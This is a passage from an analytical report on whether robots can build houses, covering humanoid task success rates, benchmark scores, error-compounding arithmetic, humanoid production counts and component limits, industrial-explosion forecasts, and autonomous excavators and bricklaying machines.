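
(Figure's text gives the last number as 9 percent, but 35 out of 420 is 8.3.)

An attempt counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task within the time limit, which was one minute per toy and three per towel, and nobody had to step in for safety. Figure set the scoring rules beforehand and had the attempts scored blind, according to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026). With this many attempts, chance can't explain a gap between 8 and 56 percent.

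These are the company's own numbers, and no independent peer review has taken place, according to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*. Figure calls the results "zero-shot", meaning that the robot had no practice, but this applies only to the homes and the objects. The robot had practised each chore elsewhere, and each chore had its own fine-tuned version of the model, so the test does not show that the robot can do chores it has not been trained on.

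The robot was also slow. In *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026), 智东西 timed the videos and found that four towels took over five minutes, or more than 75 seconds each, while tidying a living room took about a minute and a half. In one video the robot failed to pick up an object, changed its angle and tried again. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* reports that it sometimes walked round to the other side of the bed to fix a mistake. The 56 percent therefore includes tasks in which the robot corrected its own mistakes.

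### Cloth, keys and cables

Success rates vary widely with the task. Rivière and Denain collected all the results below, up to February 2026, and nearly all are the developers' own claims.

| Task | Developer | Success rate | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding over 850 napkins in 24 hours | DYNA Robotics | 99.4% | about 60% of a person's |
| Putting connectors with flexible cables into battery packs | CATL | 99% | about a person's |
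| Sorting packages for an hour | Figure | about 95% | a quarter of a person's |
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | Physical Intelligence | 95% | well below a person's |
| Threading laces through eyelets | ByteDance | 83% | a fifth of a person's |
| Folding jeans and similar items | Physical Intelligence | 75% | a tenth of a person's or less |
| "Robot Olympics" tasks, such as unlocking a door with a key | Physical Intelligence | 52% on average | a fifth of a person's, for the key |

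Robots have the highest success rates on tasks that hardly change from one repetition to the next. DYNA's robot folded napkins for 24 hours without human help and failed on only about five of 850. That is one napkin every 102 seconds, so the claim that it works at 60 percent of human speed is right only if a person takes about a minute to fold a napkin.

Cable work is probably the most relevant task for building. Rivière and Denain cite an experiment in which a robot inserted four types of plug without a failure, but it took 27 seconds per plug, and the plugs were rigid. Gemini Robotics 1.5, a model from Google DeepMind, has inserted and removed power, USB and network cables at the front of a computer. Another DeepMind robot took about four times as long as a person to lace a shoe. Rivière and Denain give no success rate for either DeepMind result, so these results show only that the tasks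 are possible. They found no robot that had tried to connect the cables inside a computer's case, where space is tight and the hand blocks the view. Robots were even further from assembling flat-pack furniture. In the closest attempt they found, a robot at Berkeley put planks in position while a person drove all the screws.

Their main complaint is that developers rarely show transfer, the ability to do the same task with new objects in a new place. A robot that has practised with one lock may have learned to open only that lock. In the Physical Intelligence videos, the robot turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had trained on the same locks.

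A two-armed industrial robot running π0.7, a Physical Intelligence model from April 2026, folded T-shirts with an 80 percent success rate, although the company had no recordings of that robot folding anything. Experienced human operators did about as well when they controlled the same robot on this task for the first time, so some of the failures may come from the robot's unfamiliar body rather than from the model.

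In Physical Intelligence's other main demonstration, a robot put a sweet potato in an air fryer. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) reports that it succeeded 5 percent of the time without guidance and 95 percent of the time with step-by-step instructions from a person. The robot could make nearly all the movements but usually couldn't work out their order, and Exame adds that it can't make toast from start to finish on a single command. The Decoder doubts that the movements were new, since the training data included a robot arm opening an air fryer's drawer and putting in a bottle. Physical Intelligence admits that it has so much data that it can hardly tell which tasks are new to the model.

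Transfer matters less to a company that wants a robot to do one job, because the company can pay for fine-tuning. In October, Physical Intelligence announced in *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) that outside developers could upload their own recordings and fine-tune its latest models. Fine-tuning suits a packing line better than a building site, where the job changes by the hour.

### Scores on shared tests

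Companies choose which tasks they publish, so shared tests, or benchmarks, give a fairer comparison. They also show that success rates in simulation can be much higher than on real robots. In *A1*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that their model succeeded in 96.6 percent of attempts on LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark, but averaged 56.7 percent on four types of real robot. On RoboChallenge, where models control real robots on a standard set of tasks, its success rate was 29 percent, just ahead of π0 at 28.3 percent.

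Part of the gap exists because LIBERO is too easy. Pan and colleagues' model scored 98.5 percent on it but only 18.2 percent on the hard setting of RoboTwin 2.0, another simulated benchmark. Scores are also low on RoboDojo, a newer simulated test. The leading model in December 2026 scored 36.05, according to 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026).

Progress has nevertheless sped up. Playground, a company that tests robot models and keeps an index of benchmark results, tracks how many tasks in five benchmarks the best model completes at least 80 percent of the time. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that this share rose from 17 to 25 percent in the year to August 2026, and then to 43 percent in the next three months. General language models now hold the top two places in the index, above every model designed for robots. Playground credits GPT-6.2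 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 with the acceleration.

Playground expects the best system to finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark within a year if the pace since September holds. That projection is based on only three months of progress, and Playground sells evaluations to the companies it ranks. It also says that most real-robot tasks remain unsolved and that the robots are still slow. Even so, the low scores from early 2026 are a poor guide to what the best models can do now. General language models may also be better than π0.7 at working out the order of steps.

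### A bearing factory at 98 percent

Robots in factories have to succeed thousands of times. In ZhaoFeng's bearing factory, Kuavo humanoids load parts with a success rate above 98 percent, according to City News Service. Each loading cycle takes them 35 to 40 seconds, while a skilled worker takes about 15 and a fixed robot arm as little as 10. The factory still uses humanoids because it often switches products, and a fixed arm can't adapt directly after each change of tools.

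At first the robots couldn't hold the parts steadily, and they needed about 15,000 rounds of grasping practice. They now handle more than ten types of part, with inner diameters from 80 to 120 mm. According to City News Service, training on simulation alone gave a score of 30 to 60, and recordings from training grounds gave about 80. The success rate rose above 98 percent only with data from the production line itself, where there are oil stains and the light changes.

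At 37.5 seconds per cycle, a robot makes 96 attempts an hour. If 2 percent fail, that is about two failures an hour for one robot and 29 for the 15 robots on the line, or about one every two minutes. The failure rate could be lower, since the reported success rate is "above 98 percent." City News Service doesn't explain what counts as a failure or who fixes it. A robot that drops a part and picks it up again loses a few seconds, while one that jams a machine could stop the line.

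The deployment at BMW was slower. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, or one every 50 seconds on average, including any waiting time.

Factories can partly make up for robots' low speed by running them for more hours a day. Rivière and Denain found that robots typically take 3 to 10 times as long as people. A robot that takes three times as long per task but works 20 hours a day needs only 1.2 times as many days for the same job as a person who works 8 hours a day. Longer days don't help if a house has to be finished in minutes. It would then take at least three such robots working together to match one person.

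### How errors compound, and what repair changes

A success rate of 98 percent is good for loading bearings because each part is a fresh start. In assembly, later steps depend on earlier ones. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, and one failure spoils the result, the chance of completing $n$ steps in a row is $p^n$. For 100 steps at 98 percent,

$$0.98^{100} \approx 0.13$$

The robot would finish the job about one time in eight.

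Figure's trials fit this pattern. Suppose each toy is a separate step with the same chance of success. To put away 14 toys 40 percent of the time, the robot needs a success rate of $0.40^{1/14}$, or about 94 percent, per toy. The version without Index succeeded 5 percent of the time, which corresponds to 81 percent per toy. Raising the rate per toy from 81 to 94 percent therefore made the robot eight times as likely to clear the whole room. With 50 toys, the version with Index would finish about 4 percent of the time.

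These calculations assume that a failure is final, and usually it isn't. A robot that notices it has missed a screw can try again. Let $q$ be the share of failures that the robot notices, and suppose it gets one more try at each, with the same chance of success. Each step now succeeds with probability

$$s = p + (1-p)\,q\,p$$

The first term is the probability that the first try succeeds. The second is the probability that the first try fails, the robot detects the failure, and the second try succeeds. With $p = 0.98$ and $q = 0.9$, $s$ is about 0.9976, and the robot completes 100 steps in a row 79 percent of the time.

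| Share of failures noticed | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 0% | 13% |
| 50% | 36% |
| 90% | 79% |
| 99% | 94% |
| 100% | 96% |

The robot's hands are equally good in every row, so the job goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding only because the robot gets better at detecting its own failures.

Further tries add much less. If the robot detects 90 percent of its failures and has unlimited tries, its chance of completing 100 steps rises only from 79 to 82 percent. The robot still misses one failure in ten, such as a plug that looks connected but isn't. A second robot could check the work, much as foremen and inspectors do on building sites. If it independently caught nine-tenths of the missed failures, the share detected would rise to 99 percent.

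Robots need to detect their failures more reliably on longer jobs. When a job has 1,000 steps instead of 100, a robot that detects 90 percent of its failures and has one retry finishes only 9 percent of the time. To have a 90 percent chance of completing 10,000 steps, a robot could leave at most about one error uncorrected in 95,000 steps.

Repairs also take time. A 2 percent failure rate lengthens the job by about 2 percent if each repair takes as long as the original step, but by 40 percent if each repair takes 20 times as long, as it might when a wall panel has to come out. Some failures, such as a broken window or a board that is too short, can't be repaired.

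The formula also overestimates how often second tries succeed. A robot that drops a part because the part is oily will probably drop it again. Trying a new angle, as the Figure robot did, is more likely to work than repeating the same movement, and models trained on examples of recoveries should do better on second tries.

The same arithmetic applies to one of the longest sequences a humanoid has completed on film. The Decoder's *figure ai shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* describes a Figure robot that carried out 61 actions in a row over four minutes while it emptied and refilled a dishwasher. Figure didn't publish an error rate or the number of attempts it took to make the film. A robot that succeeded at each action 98 percent of the time and couldn't recover from mistakes would complete all 61 actions 29 percent of the time, so three or four attempts would usually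 be enough to film one complete run.

### Touch sensing or more data

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the robot vacuum company iRobot, thinks the current approach won't produce dexterous hands. In his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that human dexterity depends on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors. He describes an experiment by the Swedish neuroscientist Roland Johansson in which a person with numbed fingertips took about four times as long to pick up and light a match, though she could see normally.

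Brooks also argues that neural networks succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers had spent decades working out how to capture those signals in a useful form. There is no such tradition for touch. Companies that train on video of human hands record what the hands looked like but not what they felt, and he thinks no amount of such video will supply the missing touch data.

Those who expect data and scale to be enough can reply that a robot doesn't have to solve the problem the way humans do. Cameras on the wrist and in the palm view contact from closer than human eyes usually do. Motor currents also give a rough estimate of force, although friction in the gears makes it less accurate. And robots have already done things that seem to require touch. The Physical Intelligence robot used a key, which the creator of the Robot Olympics challenge called "a crazy hard precision skill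 especially without any force sensing".

Their best evidence is that more data keeps helping. Figure trained four models on increasingly large parts of Index, the largest eight times the size of the smallest. Each doubling of the data reduced the error in predicting the robot's next movement, so regularly that the company could forecast the largest model's result, according to 腾讯科技. In Playground's index, precision tasks showed no measurable progress for a year, then the leading model's odds rose 21-fold in the next three months.

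None of this quite answers Brooks. A robot can handle toys, towels and bedding without knowing exactly how hard it is squeezing, so the 56 percent result is little evidence of whether it could thread a pipe. Figure's forecast was about the average prediction error rather than the success rate. That error could keep falling while the robot still fails in the fraction of a second when two parts meet, which is when touch matters most. Using a key is a better test, but the robot worked at a fifth of human speed and had probably practised on the same locks.

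The companies don't seem to be relying on vision alone. The Figure 03 robot has touch sensors in its fingertips as well as cameras in its palms, and Figure says these let it pick out single pills, which its earlier robots couldn't do. City News Service reports that investors in China are moving money from complete humanoids towards hands, touch sensors and the models that control them.

If robots have touch sensors, the remaining question is how quickly anyone can collect enough touch data. Phones and worn cameras don't record touch, so Figure's 35 minutes of video per second doesn't help. To test how much touch data matters, researchers could train the same model with and without it, then compare the two on tasks where the hand blocks the camera's view of the contact, such as starting a screw behind a panel. If Brooks is right, the model without touch data would still perform far worse,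 however much video it was trained on.

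## How many robots exist and how fast their number could grow

Both claims depend on how many robots exist as well as on what each can do. Most of the world's robots are household vacuum cleaners. The Epoch AI report *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that in 2025 manufacturers made about 33 million wheeled robots (mostly vacuums), 16 million drones, 570,000 robotic arms, 81,000 four-legged robots and 16,000 humanoids.

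The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), which represents robot makers and national robot associations, keeps the standard count of factory robot arms. The number in use rose 9 percent in 2025 to a record 5 million, and factories installed more than 600,000 that year (IFR, 2026). That is a net gain of about 410,000, so nearly a third of the new arms must have replaced old ones.

Factories have room for many more robots. IFR's *New World Robotics Data by International Federation of Robotics reveal* (2026) gives a world average of 152 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, compared with 1,066 in South Korea. If factories everywhere matched South Korea, they would have about 35 million robots. Few of these would be useful on a building site, though, because they are arms bolted in place.

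### Why counts of humanoids disagree

Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots exist. City News Service puts 2025 shipments in China alone at about 18,000, while the research firm Omdia counted 13,000 worldwide that year, according to Xinhua's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026).

The counts for 2026 differ even more. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) reports figures from the research firm Smart Analytics Global. The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026) uses Counterpoint Research's figures, and TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) uses IDC's. Chinese industry bodies give higher numbers. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports one from the Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance,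 and 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) reports another from a national industry group headed by Zhang Feng. NDTV's *China's Humanoid Robot Market Could Reach $15 Billion By 2030* (2026) reports the bank Morgan Stanley's forecasts.

| Who counted | Area | First half of 2026 | Forecast for 2026 | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | world | 19,100 | about 60,000 | 500,000 |
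| Counterpoint Research | world | over 22,000 | over 50,000 | – |
| IDC | world | nearly 25,000 | – | over 750,000 |
| Scene Application Alliance | Chinese makers | over 30,000 | – | – |
| Zhang Feng's industry group | China | over 40,000 | – | – |
| Morgan Stanley | China | – | about 50,000 | 446,000 |
| City News Service | China | – | 62,500 | – |

Some of the disagreement comes from when a robot is counted. Unitree, a large maker in Hangzhou, built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and recorded sales of 5,215, according to the company prospectus that 廖 cites. Omdia credited Unitree with 4,200. These gaps are too small to explain why one total for early 2026 is twice another, so the definitions probably differ too. Morgan Stanley leaves out prototypes and robots that companies make for research, testing or their own use, so counts that include them will be higher. Zhang's group did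 not disclose its method.

City News Service gives no source for its figure of 62,500. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) reports that, by Counterpoint's count, just over 38,000 humanoids had shipped worldwide by the end of September, including just over 16,000 in the third quarter. China could reach 62,500 on that count only with a very strong end to the year, though it would easily reach that number on Zhang's count.

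The counts do all show fast growth. Smart Analytics Global put shipments at 5,100 in the first half of 2025 and 19,100 a year later, so they doubled about every six months. Denain and Rivière found the same doubling time for 2022 to 2025. If that pace continued to 2031, manufacturers would make about 75 million humanoids that year. Denain and Rivière don't consider it a reliable trend, because doubling is much easier from a few thousand robots than from half a million.

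### Factory capacity, targets and paid work

A factory's capacity, the number of robots it could make, can be far higher than its sales. UBTECH, a robot maker in Shenzhen, sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025 and ended the year with the capacity to make more than 6,000 a year, according to 廖. Part of that gap exists because the company reached the higher capacity only at the end of the year.

UBTECH has since added a factory in Liuzhou, in southern China, which opened on 12 September 2026. Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026) reports a target of more than 10,000 robots a year, with one leaving the line every ten minutes. At that pace, the factory would make 10,000 robots in about 1,670 hours, which is less than a year of single shifts. If it ran day and night, it could make more than 50,000 a year.

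The factory's ten-minute figure is the time between finished robots, and making each one takes much longer. Each finished robot undergoes over four hours of testing of its joints, walking and load carrying, so at one robot every ten minutes, at least 24 are being tested at any moment. UBTECH had confirmed the ten-minute pace only in simulation and in the first days of operation, and Le Fil Robotique found no named customer for the factory.

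Companies can also ship far fewer robots than they target. AgiBot, the largest maker, expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots in 2026, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). It shipped about 9,700 in the first half of the year, and its 28.8 percent share of third-quarter shipments was roughly 4,600 more. To reach the low end of its target, AgiBot would have to ship over 25,000 robots in the fourth quarter, more than the whole world shipped in the third. By September it had built 20,000 robots in total, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

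Even fewer robots are doing paid work in factories. Smart Analytics Global classes more than 70 percent of shipments as industrial or commercial, but IT之家 reports that most of the growth in the third quarter came from robots that serve or guide the public in parks, shops and reception areas. AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 in one chain of theme parks by the end of the year. Counterpoint considers manufacturing and warehouse use to be still at the proof-of-concept stage, so the 15 robots in the bearing factory are fairly typical of industrial use so far. The number of robots greeting visitors is little evidence of how many could do building work, such as hanging a door.

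### Announced deployments beside the forecasts

The largest industrial contracts are small compared with the forecasts for 2030. The British company Humanoid plans to put 1,000 to 2,000 robots in the factories of Schaeffler, a German supplier of bearings and vehicle parts, by 2032. According to Reuters' *Humanoid to deploy up to 2,000 robots at Schaeffler plants*, the rollout is due to begin at two German sites between December 2026 and June 2027, and robots at one of them will handle boxes.

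In the United States, the logistics company GXO may take up to 1,000 Apollo humanoids from the robot maker Apptronik over four years. According to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026), this depends on trials starting in 2027, in which the robots must meet agreed productivity and safety targets. The first deployment would follow late that year.

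Together the two plans cover at most 3,000 robots over several years, or 0.4 percent of the humanoids that IDC expects makers to ship in 2030 alone. IDC's forecast therefore depends almost entirely on customers who have not yet committed to buying. It could still be right, since few buyers announce purchases four years ahead and many robots will go to shops or homes.

IFR does not expect mass adoption of humanoids as general factory helpers in the near or medium term, because factory work mostly requires speed and millimetre precision, at which fixed arms excel. IFR's members sell those arms, but the cycle times at the bearing factory support its point. However, recent forecasts have tended to be too low. Morgan Stanley began 2026 with a forecast of 14,000 humanoids for China that year, then raised it to 28,000 and later to 50,000. IFR forecast that factories would install 575,000 industrial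 robots in 2025, and they installed at least 600,000.

Even the bullish forecasters expect growth to slow. Smart Analytics Global predicts growth from 60,000 humanoids in 2026 to 500,000 in 2030, which is about three doublings in four years, or one every 16 months. Morgan Stanley's figures for China imply a doubling every 15 months.

### Gears, motors and buyers

The scarcest component limits how many robots anyone can build. If the world makes $S_i$ units of component $i$ in a year and each robot needs $c_i$ of them, the most robots it can make is

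$$\text{ceiling} = \min_i \frac{S_i}{c_i}$$

Denain and Rivière find that the scarcest component in humanoids is the precision gearbox, or reducer. The world makes about 3 million planetary gearboxes a year, which suit heavily loaded joints such as hips. Each humanoid needs six, so current production could supply at most about 500,000 humanoids a year. The limit is the same for another type of gearbox, common in elbows, because the world makes 2 million a year and each humanoid needs four.

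These ceilings would apply only if robot makers got the world's entire supply of gearboxes, which they won't, because other industries need them too. The supply of other components limits production less.

| Component | Humanoids a year that present world supply could support |
|---|---|
| Planetary and cycloidal gearboxes | 500,000 |
| Strain wave gearboxes | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors and precise position sensors | 1,250,000 |
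| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

Battery supply would not limit robot production. The world makes about 2 billion kilowatt-hours of batteries a year, enough for over 800 million robots with Figure 03's battery. Magnet supply is a greater risk, because robot motors generally use strong magnets that contain neodymium, a rare-earth metal, and China makes most of them. Chinese export restrictions could therefore stop an American or European robot factory long before the world ran short of motors.

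Fewer robots could be built if they had better hands, because each robot would need more gearboxes. Denain and Rivière's calculation assumes a fairly cheap robot with simple hands, whereas Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand. They estimate that designs like this could need three or more times as many gearboxes per robot. Robots that can do wiring and plumbing may therefore be harder to make in large numbers than robots that carry boxes.

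Some companies are securing their supply early. Schaeffler has also agreed to sell Humanoid at least a million actuators over five years, according to Reuters. If each robot has 20 to 40 joints with one actuator per joint, that is enough for 25,000 to 50,000 robots. Humanoid is evidently planning for many customers besides Schaeffler.

Gearboxes need precise manufacturing, but they are much easier to make than computer chips and don't require clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. They think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible if demand surges.

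New factories take longer to set up. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, but a comparable project takes two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing car plant can take 6 to 10 months. Denain and Rivière calculate from one American factory's planned output that making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet of factory space, roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. That is about 0.09 robots per square foot per year. UBTECH's target for Liuzhou implies a similar figure, about 0.07, but both figures reflect planned output, not actual production.

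Finding skilled assembly workers looks like a smaller problem. Those 20 plants would need 40,000 to 120,000 operating staff, but most wouldn't need highly advanced skills, and companies could train them while the plants are under construction.

Current shipments are about a tenth of what gearbox supply would allow, and UBTECH has had more capacity than sales, so a lack of buyers appears to be limiting shipments for now. CnTechPost's *Humanoid robots to consolidate China's export dominance, Morgan Stanley says* (2026) reports that the bank expects a billion humanoids in use by 2050 but warns of excessive competition soon and excess capacity in the long run. Unitree's revenue rose 56 percent in the first nine months of 2026, but its profit before one-off items fell 19 percent, according to Global Times' *Unitree's post-IPO results show strong revenue growth* (2026).

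### Robots that build robots

All these estimates assume that people run the factories. If robots did the work, each new batch would add to the workforce that makes the next. Suppose there are $N$ robots and each one, with its share of factories and mines, adds $g$ robots a year. Then

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = gN \quad\text{and the doubling time is}\quad \frac{\ln 2}{g} \approx \frac{0.69}{g}$$

With $g = 1$, the number of robots grows exponentially, doubling about every eight months. Output doubles ever faster only if $g$ rises, which could happen if AI systems keep improving the robots, the factories and the production methods.

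For example, if one doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes 20 percent less time than the one before, the next two take 9.6 and 7.7 months. Any number of doublings would fit within $12/(1-0.8) = 60$ months. The formula therefore implies infinitely many robots within five years, so something has to stop the acceleration before then. The disagreement is over what will stop it and how soon.

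Davidson and MacAskill are researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, they call the process an industrial explosion and divide it into three phases. AI systems first direct human workers, then autonomous machines copy themselves, and finally machines assemble products atom by atom. The paper also discusses a case for doubling times as short as a week and the limits that natural resources would set.

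AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* estimates slower growth, in which a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year. The estimate uses the US government's tables of what each industry buys from every other, because a robot needs motors, a motor needs copper and a copper mine needs machines. In effect, the whole chain from mine to robot would produce a copy of itself in about a year.

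The best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, a forecast by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen written as a story. According to Knowt's study notes, also titled *AI 2027*, factories in the story make a million robots a month by mid-2028, including specialised factory equipment, and the robot economy doubles in about a year and then faster. TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario could superintelligence arrive by 2027 and what happens next* (2025) cites the precedent of US bomber production, which went from none to one an hour in three years during the Second World War. The story's leading AI company is also rich enough to buy Ford for $40 billion.

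Counterpoint counted about 5,300 humanoids shipped a month in the third quarter of 2026. To reach the scenario's million a month from there, shipments would have to double every three months. But the million includes factory equipment, and factories already install 50,000 industrial robots a month. Counting those too, shipments would have to double about every five months. The fastest wartime growth in Denain and Rivière's collection of cases is American synthetic rubber, which grew 4.65-fold a year, doubling roughly every five months. The scenario requires growth about that fast, starting now, when most factories are still only trying humanoids out.

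Factory construction is a serious obstacle to very short doubling times. A company can start ten factories at once, but none will make anything for at least the first six months. Robots might shorten that wait, because machines that could build a house in minutes could presumably build a factory quickly too. They would still have to install and test the equipment inside it.

Mining would limit growth more as robot production rises. Ten million humanoids of 75 kg weigh 750,000 tonnes, a tiny fraction of the roughly 1.9 billion tonnes of steel the world makes each year. After 12 more doublings, one year's robots would outweigh all that steel. If production doubled annually, this would take 12 years, and companies could open new mines in that time, though many mines take longer to plan and build. If it doubled weekly, this would take less than three months. Mineral supply is therefore a very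 strong objection to weekly doubling with any technology that resembles today's, but only a weak objection to millions of robots.

Demand for so many robots depends on what they can do. Denain and Rivière point out that demand would be close to unlimited if a robot could do most manual work for a fraction of a person's wage. A robot that takes more than twice as long as a person to load a bearing has a much smaller market. To begin, the industrial explosion therefore needs both more factories and robots that can already do most of the work in them.

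### From 62,500 robots a year to 11 million

The blogger Austin Vernon (2023) estimated in *How to Build a House in One Day* that the United States would need about 11 million new robots a year for its labour force to grow at double-digit rates. He assumed that a robot is half as physically capable as a person and works 16 hours a day. Working seven days a week, such a robot would do the equivalent of 56 hours of human labour, as much as 1.4 people on 40-hour weeks. Eleven million robots would then add about 15 million workers to an American labour force of roughly 170 million, an increase of 9 percent, which is close to the double-digit growth he described.

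Vernon compares this with the roughly 10 million cars he says the country makes each year. At $20,000 and 75 kg each, the robots would bring in about half the car industry's revenue and have a fifteenth of the cars' total mass. American companies installed 38,000 industrial robots in 2025, according to IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026), and this would be about 290 times as many.

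Starting from the 62,500 humanoids that City News Service expects China to ship in 2026, the number of doublings needed is

$$\log_2\frac{11{,}000{,}000}{62{,}500} = \log_2 176 \approx 7.5$$

Since those 62,500 are spread over the year, the doublings should be counted from the middle of 2026. If shipments keep doubling every six months, they reach a rate of 11 million a year in early 2030. If they double every 15 months, as the forecasts for 2030 imply, they reach that rate in late 2035.

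The fast date is hard to believe because of the gearboxes it would require. Three doublings bring output to 500,000 by the start of 2028, which is the most that present gearbox supply allows. Gearbox makers would then have to expand about twentyfold in two years. Denain and Rivière consider 5 to 10 million humanoids a year plausible by the end of 2030, but only if demand surges at the end of 2027 and nearly everything goes to plan. On the slower schedule, gearbox makers have time to keep up, and the pace depends mainly on whether companies find the robots worth buying.

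Both dates are too early for the United States alone, because they are based on a Chinese starting figure. Figure, Agility Robotics and Tesla each shipped between 150 and 500 humanoids in 2025, according to Xinhua. Starting from a total of about 1,000, American makers would need more than 13 doublings, which would take until early 2032 if each took six months and until 2042 if each took 15 months. The United States could import Chinese robots instead if both governments allowed it.

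Building houses would take far fewer than 11 million robots. Vernon estimates that a modern house takes 1,500 to 5,000 hours of human labour, so the 900,000 single-family houses that Americans complete each year would take 1.4 to 4.5 billion hours. Each of Vernon's robots does about 2,900 hours of human work a year, so between 460,000 and 1.5 million of them could supply all of that labour if they had the skill. IDC's forecast for 2030 falls within that range, so manufacturers could plausibly make enough robots to build houses at the current US rate in the early 2030s, though nearly all the humanoids they sell today would be little help on a building site.

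## Construction machines in use and what each one does

Most robots on building sites today are excavators, truck-mounted booms and small cranes, and each does a single trade. Salar al Khafaji, who runs the Dutch bricklaying company Monumental, divides building a house into preparing the ground, putting up the shell and finishing the inside. Wessling (2026) reports in *What bricklaying has taught Monumental about robots in construction* that he sees the most robots in groundwork, few in shell building and the fewest in finishing.

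Use of these machines is growing fast from a low base. Contractor (2026) reports that contractors' use of site robots more than doubled in a year, according to a study by the research company BuiltWorlds. Al Khafaji still describes the industry as being at the small-pilot stage.

### Digging

Companies usually make an excavator autonomous by adding equipment to an ordinary one. The American company Bedrock Robotics fits sensors and a computer in a day. A site manager then sets the plan, and a neural network trained on tens of thousands of hours of fieldwork moves the machine. Gravis Robotics, from Zurich, also feeds hydraulic pressure readings into its controller so the machine can adjust when the soil changes. At a trade show in March, a visitor used a tablet to direct a 13-ton excavator to dig a trench by itself, according to Power Progress' *Gravis Robotics brings Physical AI to construction*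 (2026).

Bedrock Robotics (2025) reported that its self-driving excavators had moved over 65,000 cubic yards (about 50,000 m³) of earth at one factory site, with people supervising them and driving the trucks they filled. In August, Bedrock Robotics (2026) announced that its excavators were working without operators on three sites: a water treatment plant in Nevada and two large earthworks projects. None of these is a housing site. Built Robotics, one of the first companies in the field, has moved into driving piles for solar farms. Large, repetitive jobs suit these systems best. NDTV Profit's *Two Years After It Started, Self-Driving Excavators Venture Bedrock Robotics* puts Bedrock's value at $4.1 billion.

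Bedrock's announcements give no digging rate, but autonomy probably changes the rate very little, because the hydraulics are the same with or without a driver. An excavator with a 1 m³ bucket that takes 25 seconds per scoop would move 144 m³ an hour and dig a 100 m³ pit for a house in about 42 minutes. Autonomy saves at most a day of an operator's time per house. People still have to build the moulds for the foundation, place the steel and pour the concrete.

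### Marking out the walls

Once the foundation is ready, builders mark on it where each wall will go, traditionally with tape measures and chalk lines. Dusty Robotics, a Californian company, makes a small wheeled robot that prints the plan on the floor in ink, while a laser instrument on a tripod tracks the robot's position. Workers have to sweep the floor first, and the robot can't print through a puddle or under a stack of boards. It mainly helps prevent mistakes, since a wall in the wrong place is expensive to move.

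Bricklaying robots can work without the marks. Monumental scans the site to make a 3D model and aligns it with the architect's design, which reveals differences of a few millimetres between the drawing and the real building. The robots then use their cameras to find their position in the model, according to IO+'s *Monumental raises $32M for robots that lay bricks* (2026).

### Laying bricks from a truck

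Hadrian X, made by the Australian company FBR, is the fastest bricklaying machine. It drives to the site as a truck and unfolds a 32-metre boom. New Atlas' *Bricklaying robots can now build tennis-court-sized walls in 4 hours* (2023) describes how it works.

1. Workers load pallets of large blocks into the back.
2. Robots inside the truck unpack the blocks and cut some to size with a circular saw.
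3. Small shuttles carry the blocks along the boom one by one.
4. The machine coats each block with adhesive, which replaces mortar, and sets it in place. The joint is secure within 45 minutes.

The long boom spares the crew from putting up scaffolding, but it magnifies every wobble. If the truck tilts by a tenth of a degree, the tip of the boom moves by

$$32 \times \tan(0.1^\circ) \approx 0.056 \text{ m}$$

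or 5.6 cm, which would ruin a wall. FBR's control system therefore corrects for movement and vibration while the boom is laying. In the first outdoor test of the current design, in 2023, some blocks were visibly out of line.

Quoted speeds for Hadrian X vary by a factor of nearly three. The RIBA Journal, a British architecture magazine, gives an average of 174 blocks an hour. FBR claims a maximum of 360, and in 2023 it expected to reach 500. The most informative figures come from a factory test in October 2025, when the machine built a whole test structure in 1 hour 21 minutes, including nine minutes of delays, at about 36 m² of wall an hour, according to FBR's half-year filing (FBR, 2026). A later FBR filing (2026) gives the rate as more than 285 blocks an hour.

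At 36 m² an hour, the test structure had about 49 m² of wall. A house needs several times as much. In March 2026, a modular building company called AMOVEO ordered at least 5,400 m² of wall from FBR, according to Finance News Network's *FBR Secures Binding Agreement for Robotic Wall Construction*. If that volume covers the 20 homes that FBR wants on order for the year, each home has about 270 m² of wall. Hadrian X would lay it in

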